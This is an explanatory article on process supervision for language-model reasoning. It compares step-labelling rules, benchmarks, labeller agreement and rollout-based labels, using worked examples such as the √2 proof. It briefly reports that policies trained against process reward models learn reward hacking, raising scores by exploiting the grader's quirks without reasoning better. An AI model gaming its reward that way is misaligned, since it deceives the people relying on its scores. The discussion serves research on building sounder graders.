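# What counts as a correct step in informal reasoning under process supervision

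## What does process supervision ask a grader to judge?

In process supervision, a grader judges each step of a large language model's written reasoning, either to train the model or to choose among its outputs. A large language model is a program that produces text, and researchers use the term "chain of thought" for the reasoning it writes out before it answers a problem. The chain may be four lines long for a school arithmetic problem and can fill pages for an olympiad problem.

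Outcome supervision, the alternative that takes less work, checks only the final answer. If the answer to a problem is 42, a short program can compare the model's last line with 42 and ignore the lines above it. Process supervision needs a verdict on each of those lines, so it needs a rule for when a step is correct. That rule is hard to write because even in mathematics, the clearest case of stepwise reasoning, authors leave gaps on purpose and experts sometimes disagree about whether an argument is valid.

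### Steps and scores

A step is a unit of written reasoning that gets its own grade. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convenience. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained their model to put each step on a new line so that a program could split the solution at the line breaks. A line can contain one subtraction or a whole chain of algebra.

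People cannot grade millions of lines, so researchers usually train a second model to do it. This is a process reward model, or PRM. It reads the question and the solution up to step $i$, and it returns a number, usually between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \text{PRM}(\text{question}, \text{step}_1, \dots, \text{step}_i)$$

Some process reward models score a step directly. Others, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls generative, first write a critique of the step and then score it.

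The scores have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, the policy (the model that writes the solutions) produces N attempts at a problem and the PRM picks one. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning tests a grader more severely because the policy can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

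Choosing between whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ into a single number, usually the product $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$, the minimum of the $r_i$, or the last score $r_n$. Suppose a four-step solution has scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, and a ten-step solution has 0.9 at every step. The short solution ranks higher by the product (0.38 against 0.35) and by the last score (0.95 against 0.9), but the long one ranks higher by the minimum (0.9 against 0.5).

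Which formula makes sense depends on what a step score means. If $r_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained their PRM to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. The last score then covers the whole solution, and a product would count uncertainty about an early step again at every later step.

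Lightman and colleagues used the product, while noting that it slightly penalises long solutions. In their tests, choosing solutions by the product solved 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum solved 77.6%. Formulas with similar accuracy can still pick different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) used one PRM's scores on 500 competition problems to compare the product with the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length. The two formulas picked different solutions on 216 of the problems, yet the product's picks had the right final answer on 372 problems and the geometric mean's on 369.

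### Four meanings of "correct"

A grader who calls a step correct might mean that the statement is true, or that it follows from what came before. She might also mean that the intended reader can check whether it holds, using the page and what he already knows, or that it helps by moving the solution towards its goal. A step can easily meet one of these standards and fail another, as some invented steps show.

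| Step | True? | Follows? | Can the reader check it? | Helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4", where the problem needs 16/64 in lowest terms | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "So 7 × 8 + 1 = 55", after an earlier line "7 × 8 = 54" | no | yes | yes | no |
| "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime", without working, for a reader with a pencil, in a proof that needs the fact | yes | yes | no | yes |
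| "q + 0 = q", in the middle of a proof about q | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "π = 22/7", in finding the area of a circle of radius 7 to the nearest whole number | no | no | yes | yes |

(The last one does give the right area, 154.)

Lines like the one about 55 fill the second half of many wrong solutions. Chi and Wang (2026) deliberately construct such solutions in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They start from a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, insert an error at a chosen step, and recompute everything after it to be consistent with the error. They define the first error as the first step that the earlier steps do not support, so the deciding question is whether a step follows from those before it.

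Graders can agree on exactly where a solution went wrong and still give opposite labels to most of its lines, because they can treat the coherent lines after the error differently. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) marks every later step incorrect. A grader who asked only whether each line follows from the lines before it would mark the coherent lines correct.

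### The running example: the square root of 2

The following proof shows that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it.

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Squaring both sides gives p² = 2q².
3. So p² is even.
4. p squared is even, so p is even.
5. Write p = 2k. Then 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k².
6. So q² is even, and q is even as well.
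7. Now p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts line 1.

This is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose for a human reader. The author trusts the reader to fill in small details, including in step 4.

Asking whether step 4 is true is a little awkward, because the proof starts from a false assumption. No such p and q exist, so "p is even" describes no actual number. A grader can instead ask whether the general claim behind the step is true, namely that whenever the square of a whole number is even, the number itself is even. This claim is true because any odd number has the form 2m + 1, and its square, 4m² + 4m + 1, is odd.

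So step 4 does follow from step 3, given ordinary facts about whole numbers, but the proof leaves out the argument about odd numbers. The step is a gap, meaning that it states a conclusion without the reasoning needed to derive it from what came before.

The omission matters because the same argument would also seem to prove that the square root of 4 is irrational. If √4 = p/q, then p² = 4q², so p² is divisible by 4, so p is divisible by 4, and the rest leads to the same contradiction. But √4 is 2. The error is in the counterpart of step 4, since 2² is divisible by 4 and 2 is not. The sound step looks the same on the page as the unsound one because the author left out the reason that makes it sound.

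A grader could pass step 4 as it stands, require a reason, or fail it. Passing it seems right for an ordinary mathematical reader, because the claim is true, it advances the proof, and anyone comfortable with odd and even numbers can supply the reason in seconds. The case for requiring a reason is strongest when the grader wants to know whether the writer understands the step, since a student or model that had merely memorised the sentence would write the same line. The missing reason also matters for a beginner meeting a first proof, because it is much of what there is to learn. Failing the step outright makes sense only under a rule that every inference must rest on something the proof states or cites.

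A grader with only two labels must pass or fail a step, so it cannot require a reason for it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that their labels for true but poorly justified steps can differ from those of ProcessBench, a test of how well models locate errors in solutions. Under the ProcessBench rule, a step that lacks a reason passes unless the omission makes the solution itself invalid.

A formal proof removes this discretion. It is written in an exact language in which every inference follows a stated rule, so a program can check it. Programs for writing and checking such proofs, such as Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar, are called proof assistants. In Lean, the user builds a proof with commands called tactics. For Lean to accept step 4, the writer has to cite a lemma that covers it, prove it on the spot, or call a tactic that finds the proof automatically.

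### From Ought's argument to the graders of 2026

The case for judging reasoning came before most of the experiments. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation that wanted AI to support careful reasoning, gives two reasons for it. First, many important questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, have no outcome to train on. Second, where an outcome measure does exist, a capable enough system has an incentive to game it. Ought compared judging reasoning to the case of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the parts, although they had never watched a similar telescope deploy.

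Ought meant process supervision to cover whole systems whose components each have a role that a person can understand, not just individual lines of algebra. It also conceded that training on outcomes had historically beaten more structured designs in vision and language. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, a later Alignment Forum post, reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky credited the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A 2025 update to the post adds a newer name for the idea, MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

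Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison, on grade-school word problems. The approaches had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for a model trained on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The difference in reasoning errors was larger. Among solutions with the right final answer, the best earlier system made at least one wrong step in 14.0% of cases, and their best system did so in 3.4%.

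The 3.4% figure is weaker evidence for step labels than it looks, because the best system combined imitation of human solutions with a reward model trained on final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that the output of such a reward model matched human judgments of the steps more closely than it matched the final-answer labels. They cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset. The 3.4% is also noisy. It falls to 0.0% if both raters must see an error and rises to 6.8% if one is enough.

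Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved to harder competition problems and far more feedback, using the PRM800K dataset of about 800,000 human step labels. Choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, their process reward model (PRM) picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for majority vote. They attributed the gain to credit assignment, since a step label locates a mistake that the model would otherwise have to infer from a wrong final answer. They scored every pick by its final answer, so the result is direct evidence that step grading finds right answers but only indirect evidence that it finds sound reasoning. They also did not use the PRM to train the model that generated the solutions.

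The Chinese company DeepSeek did look into that kind of training, and decided against it. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers rewarded reasoning by simple rules: is the final answer right, and does the output have the required format? With those rewards, one model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team gave three reasons for giving up PRMs:

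- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a given step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A PRM that supplies the reward leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without reasoning any better. Retraining the PRM then costs computing power and complicates the whole process.

The team still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the resources PRMs require in large-scale training. Two of the three complaints are about the lack of a definition of a correct step, and these would apply even if nobody trained a policy against a PRM.

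By November 2025 the same company was grading reasoning again because it had turned to written proofs, which may have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores the whole proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. A PRM would instead grade each line. The square-root-of-2 proof, with step 4 unexplained, could plausibly earn 1 or 0.5.

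The approach produced strong provers. Shao and colleagues report a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed the same reward design to train one of the models behind a system that competed at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Their model graders had put the total at about 32 because they gave too much credit to two proofs that the official markers awarded one point each.

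PRMs in the strict sense play a smaller role in 2026. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) treats automatic checking of answers and code as the foundation of reasoning training, and learned graders as an extension. *VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that policies exploit quirks in a PRM when its scores are the main reward. PRMs have become less reliable even for selection. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al.) tested seven language models and found that PRMs improved ordinary mathematical models but did not help reasoning models, and sometimes made them worse.

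Judging the process seems to work better as an addition to the answer check. In *PRIME* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.1% accuracy when rewarded for the final answer alone and 41.7% when the reward also required consistent reasoning. Formal proofs offer another way to avoid relying on a learned grader. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the result of Lean's check on each tactic as the step reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have since used Lean's checks to label about 152,000 steps of informal proofs without human annotators, and then trained verifiers that take only the prose as input.

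## What were human labellers told to count as a correct step?

Researchers have given human labellers quite different definitions of a correct step. A process reward model learns to predict the labels it trains on, so in practice the labelling guide defines correctness for the model.

### The major-mistake rule

Uesato and colleagues used one of the simplest rules. They showed annotators a grade-school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step had a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Every step before the first major mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

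The first half of this rule tests whether a step is true. The second half is a weak test of whether the step helps, since a step can contribute nothing and still pass as long as nobody has to undo it. The unexplained step 4 of the √2 proof passes easily. The rule doesn't require that a step follow from the earlier ones or that a reader be able to check it.

One of their examples is a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A model worked out that he uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. Outcome supervision would reward the whole solution because the answer is right, but the solution fails under the major-mistake rule because a day does not contain two days.

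*AutoPRM* (2024) adapted the rule for arithmetic and commonsense questions so that a step fails if its *reasoning* is incorrect, whereas Uesato and colleagues had asked about its *information*. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 gives correct information by incorrect reasoning, so the two versions could give that step opposite labels.

The 14.0% and 3.4% reasoning error rates also come from different graders and different systems, so the fall between them is not quite a like-for-like comparison. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark 200 right-answer solutions from each of ten of their own models, while the 14.0% comes from earlier work on a different model. Comparing results within the study is cleaner. When a model trained on human-written solutions chose its answer by majority vote, 11.4% of its right-answer solutions contained an error. When a PRM trained on the major-mistake labels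 chose the answer, 3.5% did. Both figures are noisy (4.8–18.0% and 0.5–6.5%, depending on whether both raters or just one had to see the error), but they were marked under the same rule.

### Great, okay and bad

Lightman and colleagues asked for much more. Their PRM800K labels are positive, neutral and negative, and the instructions for phase 2, which produced about 95% of the data, call these Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step has to meet four conditions:

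- It is correct, meaning that nothing it states is wrong.
- It is verifiable. A labeller should need no more than about 30 seconds to confirm it, or somewhat longer if rusty in that area of mathematics. Using a calculator for simple sums is fine. If the labeller wants pencil and paper, the step is Bad, because the writer did not explain it well enough. The labeller may look up a theorem, but if a quick search doesn't find it, the step is Bad too.
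- It is appropriate, so it fits the context of the previous steps.
- It is insightful, in the sense that a smart person might reasonably try it.

An Okay step is correct, checkable and appropriate but adds nothing. It might repeat the problem, complain that the problem is hard, or say "Great job!". Almost everything else is Bad, including gibberish and obvious dead ends.

The guide gives some detail on whether a step is true, on checking it and on whether it helps, but surprisingly little on whether it follows from earlier steps. It lists non sequiturs among the Bad features, next to off-topic text, and requires a final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning. For any other line, the labeller mainly has to confirm that the statement is true, by whatever quick means are available.

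The 30-second limit makes correctness depend on the labeller and their tools. Step 4 of the √2 proof should pass, since a labeller can think through the case of odd numbers in that time. The bad version, "p² is divisible by 4, so p is divisible by 4", fails as soon as the labeller tries p = 2. The bare claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime is harder to judge. Nobody can check it by hand in 30 seconds, but a labeller can find the factors with a search engine, and labellers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as looking up a theorem.

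A quick check can also let through a step that merely looks right. Lightman and colleagues give an example from their trained PRM. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the problem is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a step that counted five ways to swap the same colour, one per colour, out of 30 possible outcomes. There are actually ten ways, because Bob's bag holds two balls of whichever colour Alice gave him, so the answer is 1/3 instead of 1/6. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

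The "insightful" condition conflicts with the major-mistake rule. OpenAI wanted its model to learn to recover from failed attempts, so a sensible step can still be rated Great even if its direction turns out to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues' rule counts the same step as a major mistake if the solver has to undo it.

Whether a step is insightful can also depend on where it comes in the solution. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000, and the solution lists 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and so on. The first few lines are Great. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, the same kind of line becomes Okay, because by then the solver is stalling instead of noticing that the last digits repeat. OpenAI told labellers that they did not have to be completely systematic about such cases.

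### Solving x² + x = 0

The most instructive example in the guide is a three-line solution of x² + x = 0:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. Provided that x ≠ 0, dividing both sides by x gives x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

Line 1 is good. Line 2 is good, or perhaps only okay because it leaves the reader unsure what happens if x is 0. Line 3 is bad because the solver never went back to x = 0, which also solves the equation.

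Line 2 is true, since it covers only the case where x is not 0. The solution's error is that it omits the case where x is 0. OpenAI's labellers had to assign that omission to a line, and the guide assigns it to the line where the solver claims to have finished. The major-mistake rule gives the same result, because the solver could still add the missing case without undoing line 2.

The guide then treats the problem as a proof, apparently that every solution is an integer. The writer observes that −1 is an integer, declares the proof done and ends with "QED". The guide labels that last line bad. It labels "QED" good if the writer first adds that the remaining case, x = 0, is also an integer. "QED" makes no mathematical claim that a labeller could check, so its label is a judgement on the whole argument, although a PRM trains on it as one more step.

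### What the neutral label changed

Lightman and colleagues screened labellers for phase 2 with 30 problems and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time. They also mixed 10 to 20 check problems into each round of labelling and removed people whose quality fell too far. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of reaching it.

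The labellers mostly saw solutions with a mistake. To get more from each label, the researchers picked solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the phase 2 solutions reached the correct answer. PRM800K therefore contains relatively few cases like Tyrion's face masks, where the labeller has to notice faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

The line between Great and Okay is also unclear in practice. In one record from the dataset, a model tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Its first line restates the goal, and its second proposes to factor both numbers into primes and look for the common ones. The labeller marked both lines neutral. That seems right for the first, but the second describes the method that solves the problem, and under the guide, setting a direction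 counts as a contribution.

Lightman and colleagues described neutral steps in two ways. In the body of their paper, the neutral label is for ambiguous steps, such as one that is "subtly misleading". In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress. A misleading step doesn't obviously fit the appendix's description.

Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative made little difference to how often the PRM chose a correct answer. Its success rate was 78.2%, almost six points above the outcome-trained reward model, when neutral steps counted as positive and the step scores were multiplied. Counting neutral steps as negative gave 77.4%. Using the minimum step score instead of the product gave 77.6% with neutral steps as positive and 77.8% with them as negative. On the 500 test problems, the highest and lowest of these four rates differ by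 four problems.

A likely reason is that most neutral steps are true and appear in both right and wrong solutions. If so, how a PRM treats them makes little difference to how well it identifies correct final answers. The result doesn't show that the distinction is worthless, because a test based only on final answers can't measure whether a PRM prefers solutions without padding.

### Missing reasons and wasted steps

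Later guides dropped the 30-second limit, and most of them paid more attention to whether a step follows logically. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the earliest error in each of 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition or olympiad problems. They listed four kinds of error: mathematical (such as a wrong calculation), logical (an invalid deduction), conceptual (a misunderstood idea) and completeness (an omission that affects the solution's validity). They counted redundant steps as correct and, beyond the list, encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise.

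Song, Su and colleagues (2025) count redundant steps as errors in their benchmark, *PRMBench*, even though they accept that redundancy does not affect correctness. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, insert faults into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The faults include unnecessary steps, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps, missing premises and false statements made with great confidence. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the altered solutions and found the alteration correct and reasonable in over 92% of them.

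One of the altered solutions shows how easily the meanings of "correct" get mixed up. Its first six lines are sound and reduce a product of cosine terms to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then added a detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines. Line 9 is the true identity sin A + sin B = 2 sin((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2), and line 14 is a true remark that the detour doesn't help to compute the product. The benchmark labels both lines as errors, so a Gemini model that gave both full marks lost credit.

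Dedicated PRMs did worst on redundancy, averaging 50.5, about the same as random guessing, while human volunteers scored 80.2. But many PRMs learned from labels under which a redundant step is acceptable, so their low scores probably reflect, at least in part, a different definition of a correct step rather than a failure to apply this one.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest guide. It covers recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or something else with no short answer to check. A step must be both correct and sufficiently supported. If a solution says that X follows from Y, the step gets no credit unless the solution has justified Y and applied it properly. This is close to how competition markers treat whole proofs.

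Checking a step to that standard takes much longer than 30 seconds. Pandit and colleagues report more than 500 hours of human work, including three rounds of review, on 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes a step. The annotators marked 780 of the steps incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

PRMs that scored well under the looser guide did badly on Hard2Verify. One of the best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems as well as a stricter standard, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct.

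The table shows which of the four meanings each guide tests.

| Guide | True? | Follows? | Can the reader check it? | Helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major-mistake rule | yes | no | no | only if the solver must undo the step |
| PRM800K | yes | barely | yes, in about 30 seconds | yes, this separates positive from neutral |
| ProcessBench | yes | yes | only where a missing reason affects validity | no |
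| PRMBench | yes | yes | no | yes, redundancy is a fault |
| Hard2Verify | yes | yes, and from justified claims | yes, through the demand for support | no |

### After the first error

The solution about 20! and 200,000 has 16 lines, and the first mistake is in line 3, where the model writes 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴. But 2⁵ · 10⁴ is 320,000, and the correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeller correctly marked the line negative, and the labelling ended there.

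Most of what follows is good. Lines 4 to 14 work out the prime factors of 20! and explain how to compare two factorisations, without using line 3. Line 15 correctly states that 2 and 5 are the only primes the two numbers share, but it gives their lowest powers as 9 and 4. The 9 comes from the mistake in line 3 and should be 6. Line 16 gives the answer as 320,000, which follows from the earlier lines but is false, since it is larger than one of the numbers it is supposed to divide.

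The major-mistake rule makes all 14 lines from line 3 onwards incorrect. Lightman and colleagues left the last 13 unlabelled to keep labelling cheap and the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is.

ProcessBench also records only the position of the first error, but Zheng and colleagues gave a more basic reason. They thought it debatable whether to call valid algebra correct when it uses a wrong value from an earlier step. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues count a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier one, even if its own working is sound. By that rule, lines 4 to 14 of the 20! solution pass, and lines 15 and 16 fail.

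Stopping at the first error suits short solutions better than the long reasoning that newer models write, in which a model often corrects an earlier mistake. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, the correction counts as wrong too. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish error propagation, where later steps build on the mistake, from error cessation, where the reasoning recovers from it. They used a language model as the judge to produce 1.7 million training samples. The PRM they trained on these outperformed existing open-source PRMs at guiding a search, choosing among solutions and judging steps. This is decent evidence that steps after the first error are worth grading, but it doesn't show how far people would agree on where an error stops mattering.

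Under the PRM800K guide, labellers could rate a step Great if it pointed out an earlier mistake. But labelling stopped at the first mistake spotted, so this could only happen when the labeller had missed the earlier mistake.

Annotators can also avoid the problem by correcting the mistake. For *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark in which models use software tools to answer questions, annotators marked a step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer. If it wasn't, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version. Each later step therefore followed sound ones, so its label didn't depend on how the guide treated inherited errors. Uesato and colleagues had also tried asking for corrected steps, but gave up because annotators tended to stay too close to the reference solution even when the model was following a different valid approach, and because there was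 no easy way to measure whether two corrections agreed.

First-error grading is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that, on ProcessBench, a PRM trained with large-scale process supervision did best, while one trained on pseudo-labels, a cheap automatic substitute, did very badly.

### How far labellers agreed

Uesato and colleagues measured agreement on two tasks. When annotators looked for the first incorrect step, pairs of them agreed 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.915. This slightly overstates agreement, because the researchers had already removed the annotators who disagreed most on the same problems.

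The second task was to say whether a solution with a *right* final answer was free of errors. Raw agreement was still 87%, but kappa fell to 0.34. Most of these solutions are fine, so two raters could agree about 80% of the time by chance. Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop to the fact that flaws in these solutions can be subtle, whereas a wrong answer often comes with a fairly clear-cut mistaken step. This is a problem for process supervision because checking the final answer can't reveal errors in right-answer solutions.

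Expert labellers also disagree. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, and added a fourth and then a fifth if needed until three agreed.

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | First three experts agreed, flawed solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
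| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Some of the gap between the last two columns comes from the task itself, because experts who agree that a solution contains an error can still place it on different lines, whereas there is only one way to mark a solution as error-free. Agreement also falls as the problems get harder, which is more difficult to explain this way, especially as the experts had reference solutions to help them. The table leaves out the worst cases, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly those on which no three of the five experts could agree.

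Lightman and colleagues published their 75% entry bar but no rate of agreement between labellers, so it is not known how consistently people told Great steps from Okay ones. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents and reason about them, gives some reason to expect inconsistency. A language model labelled the steps, and frontier models then audited its labels. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the grader had to decide whether the text added "new useful information".

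## Can a step be graded by how often it leads to the right answer?

Human labels are slow to collect, and labellers often disagree about the less obvious errors, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. The usual method is to cut a solution off after the step being graded, have a language model finish it several times, and count how many attempts reach the known answer. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the model is called the completer.

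### How rollout labelling works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this method to train a PRM without human step labels. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing it out many times, and they defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The procedure is:

1. Take a problem with a known answer a* and a model's solution to it.
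2. Cut the solution after step i.
3. Give the completer the problem and the first i steps, and sample N continuations, which end in answers a₁, …, a_N.
4. Count the K answers that equal a*.

The count gives either of two labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the problem is to find how many diagonals a 12-sided polygon has. The answer is 54, because each corner has diagonals to 9 others, and 12 × 9 counts every diagonal twice.

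One solver begins by writing that each corner has 10 diagonals. This is false because the solver excluded the two neighbouring corners but not the corner itself. Suppose that five of N = 8 rollouts correct the error and reach 54, while the other three keep it and reach 60. The step then gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of 1.

Another solver writes that adding a corner to an n-sided polygon creates n − 1 new diagonals. This is true, and you can use it to solve the problem by starting from a triangle and adding nine corners. But this route needs a lot of bookkeeping. If a weak completer makes a mistake in all eight attempts, both labels are 0, and the valid step scores lower than the false one.

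### What the number measures

The soft label estimates the chance that this completer will reach the right answer from this point. That covers only one of the four meanings of "correct", whether the step helps, and only in a narrow sense. It leaves out whether the step is true, whether it follows, and whether the intended reader can check it. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 would probably score close to 1, and so would taking π to be 22/7 when the answer only has to be right to the nearest whole number.

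The method also needs a final answer to check each completion against. The √2 proof has none, because the problem already states the conclusion. If a program checked only that each completion ended with "so √2 is irrational", nearly any line would score 1.

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is one half, the soft label will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains on the count itself, K successes in N tries, because a PRM that learns to match the fraction may be fitting noise.

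A different problem with the hard label is that it accepts more false steps as the number of rollouts, N, grows. If the completer recovers from a false step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 1 − 0.95^N, or 19% for four rollouts, 34% for eight and 96% for 64. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they labelled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts were right 86% of the time, but accuracy fell with more rollouts, apparently because more wrong steps passed.

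The labels were still useful for finding answers. Reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on them raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems, while using an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. The PRM was also better at selecting right answers than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which writes differently from the open models they were testing.

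As a result, "process reward model" now has two meanings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term for models that estimate the chance of eventual success, and others for models that judge whether a step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the second meaning, and counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before it. Under that definition, the 10-diagonals step fails and the step about adding a corner passes.

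### Rollouts against judges and people

The best comparison of the labelling methods is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first tried to build a PRM from rollout labels alone and was disappointed with the results. It then trained otherwise similar PRMs on rollout labels, on labels from a language model that read and judged each step, and on the human labels in PRM800K. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions.

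The PRMs were tested in two ways. On ProcessBench, a PRM gets a high F1 score only if it both locates the first error in flawed solutions and accepts sound ones. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and is scored on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
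| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) did better than all three PRMs, so I wouldn't put much weight on their order there. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger.

Part of the explanation is that best-of-8 selection gives full credit for a right answer with bad reasoning, so a PRM that rejects such a solution can score lower. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Averaged over four sets of problems, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%. One would expect the low Math-Shepherd figure from its labelling method, because if a solution reached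 the right answer despite a false step, a rollout from that step can easily do the same.

How well rollout labels work also depends on the difficulty of the problems. On grade-school problems, a PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels found errors better than one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained PRM scored 19.8 against 44.3 for the one trained on human labels, and it accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions. This is probably because completers often fail on hard problems even when every step so far is valid.

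To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues used a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the data passed the filter, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released, which was trained on a larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5 on the same benchmark.

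After filtering, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a correct step should count as correct, whereas a soft label lowers its score whenever the completer later makes a mistake. They also found that the most lenient threshold worked best, where a step is labeled incorrect only if all eight rollouts fail.

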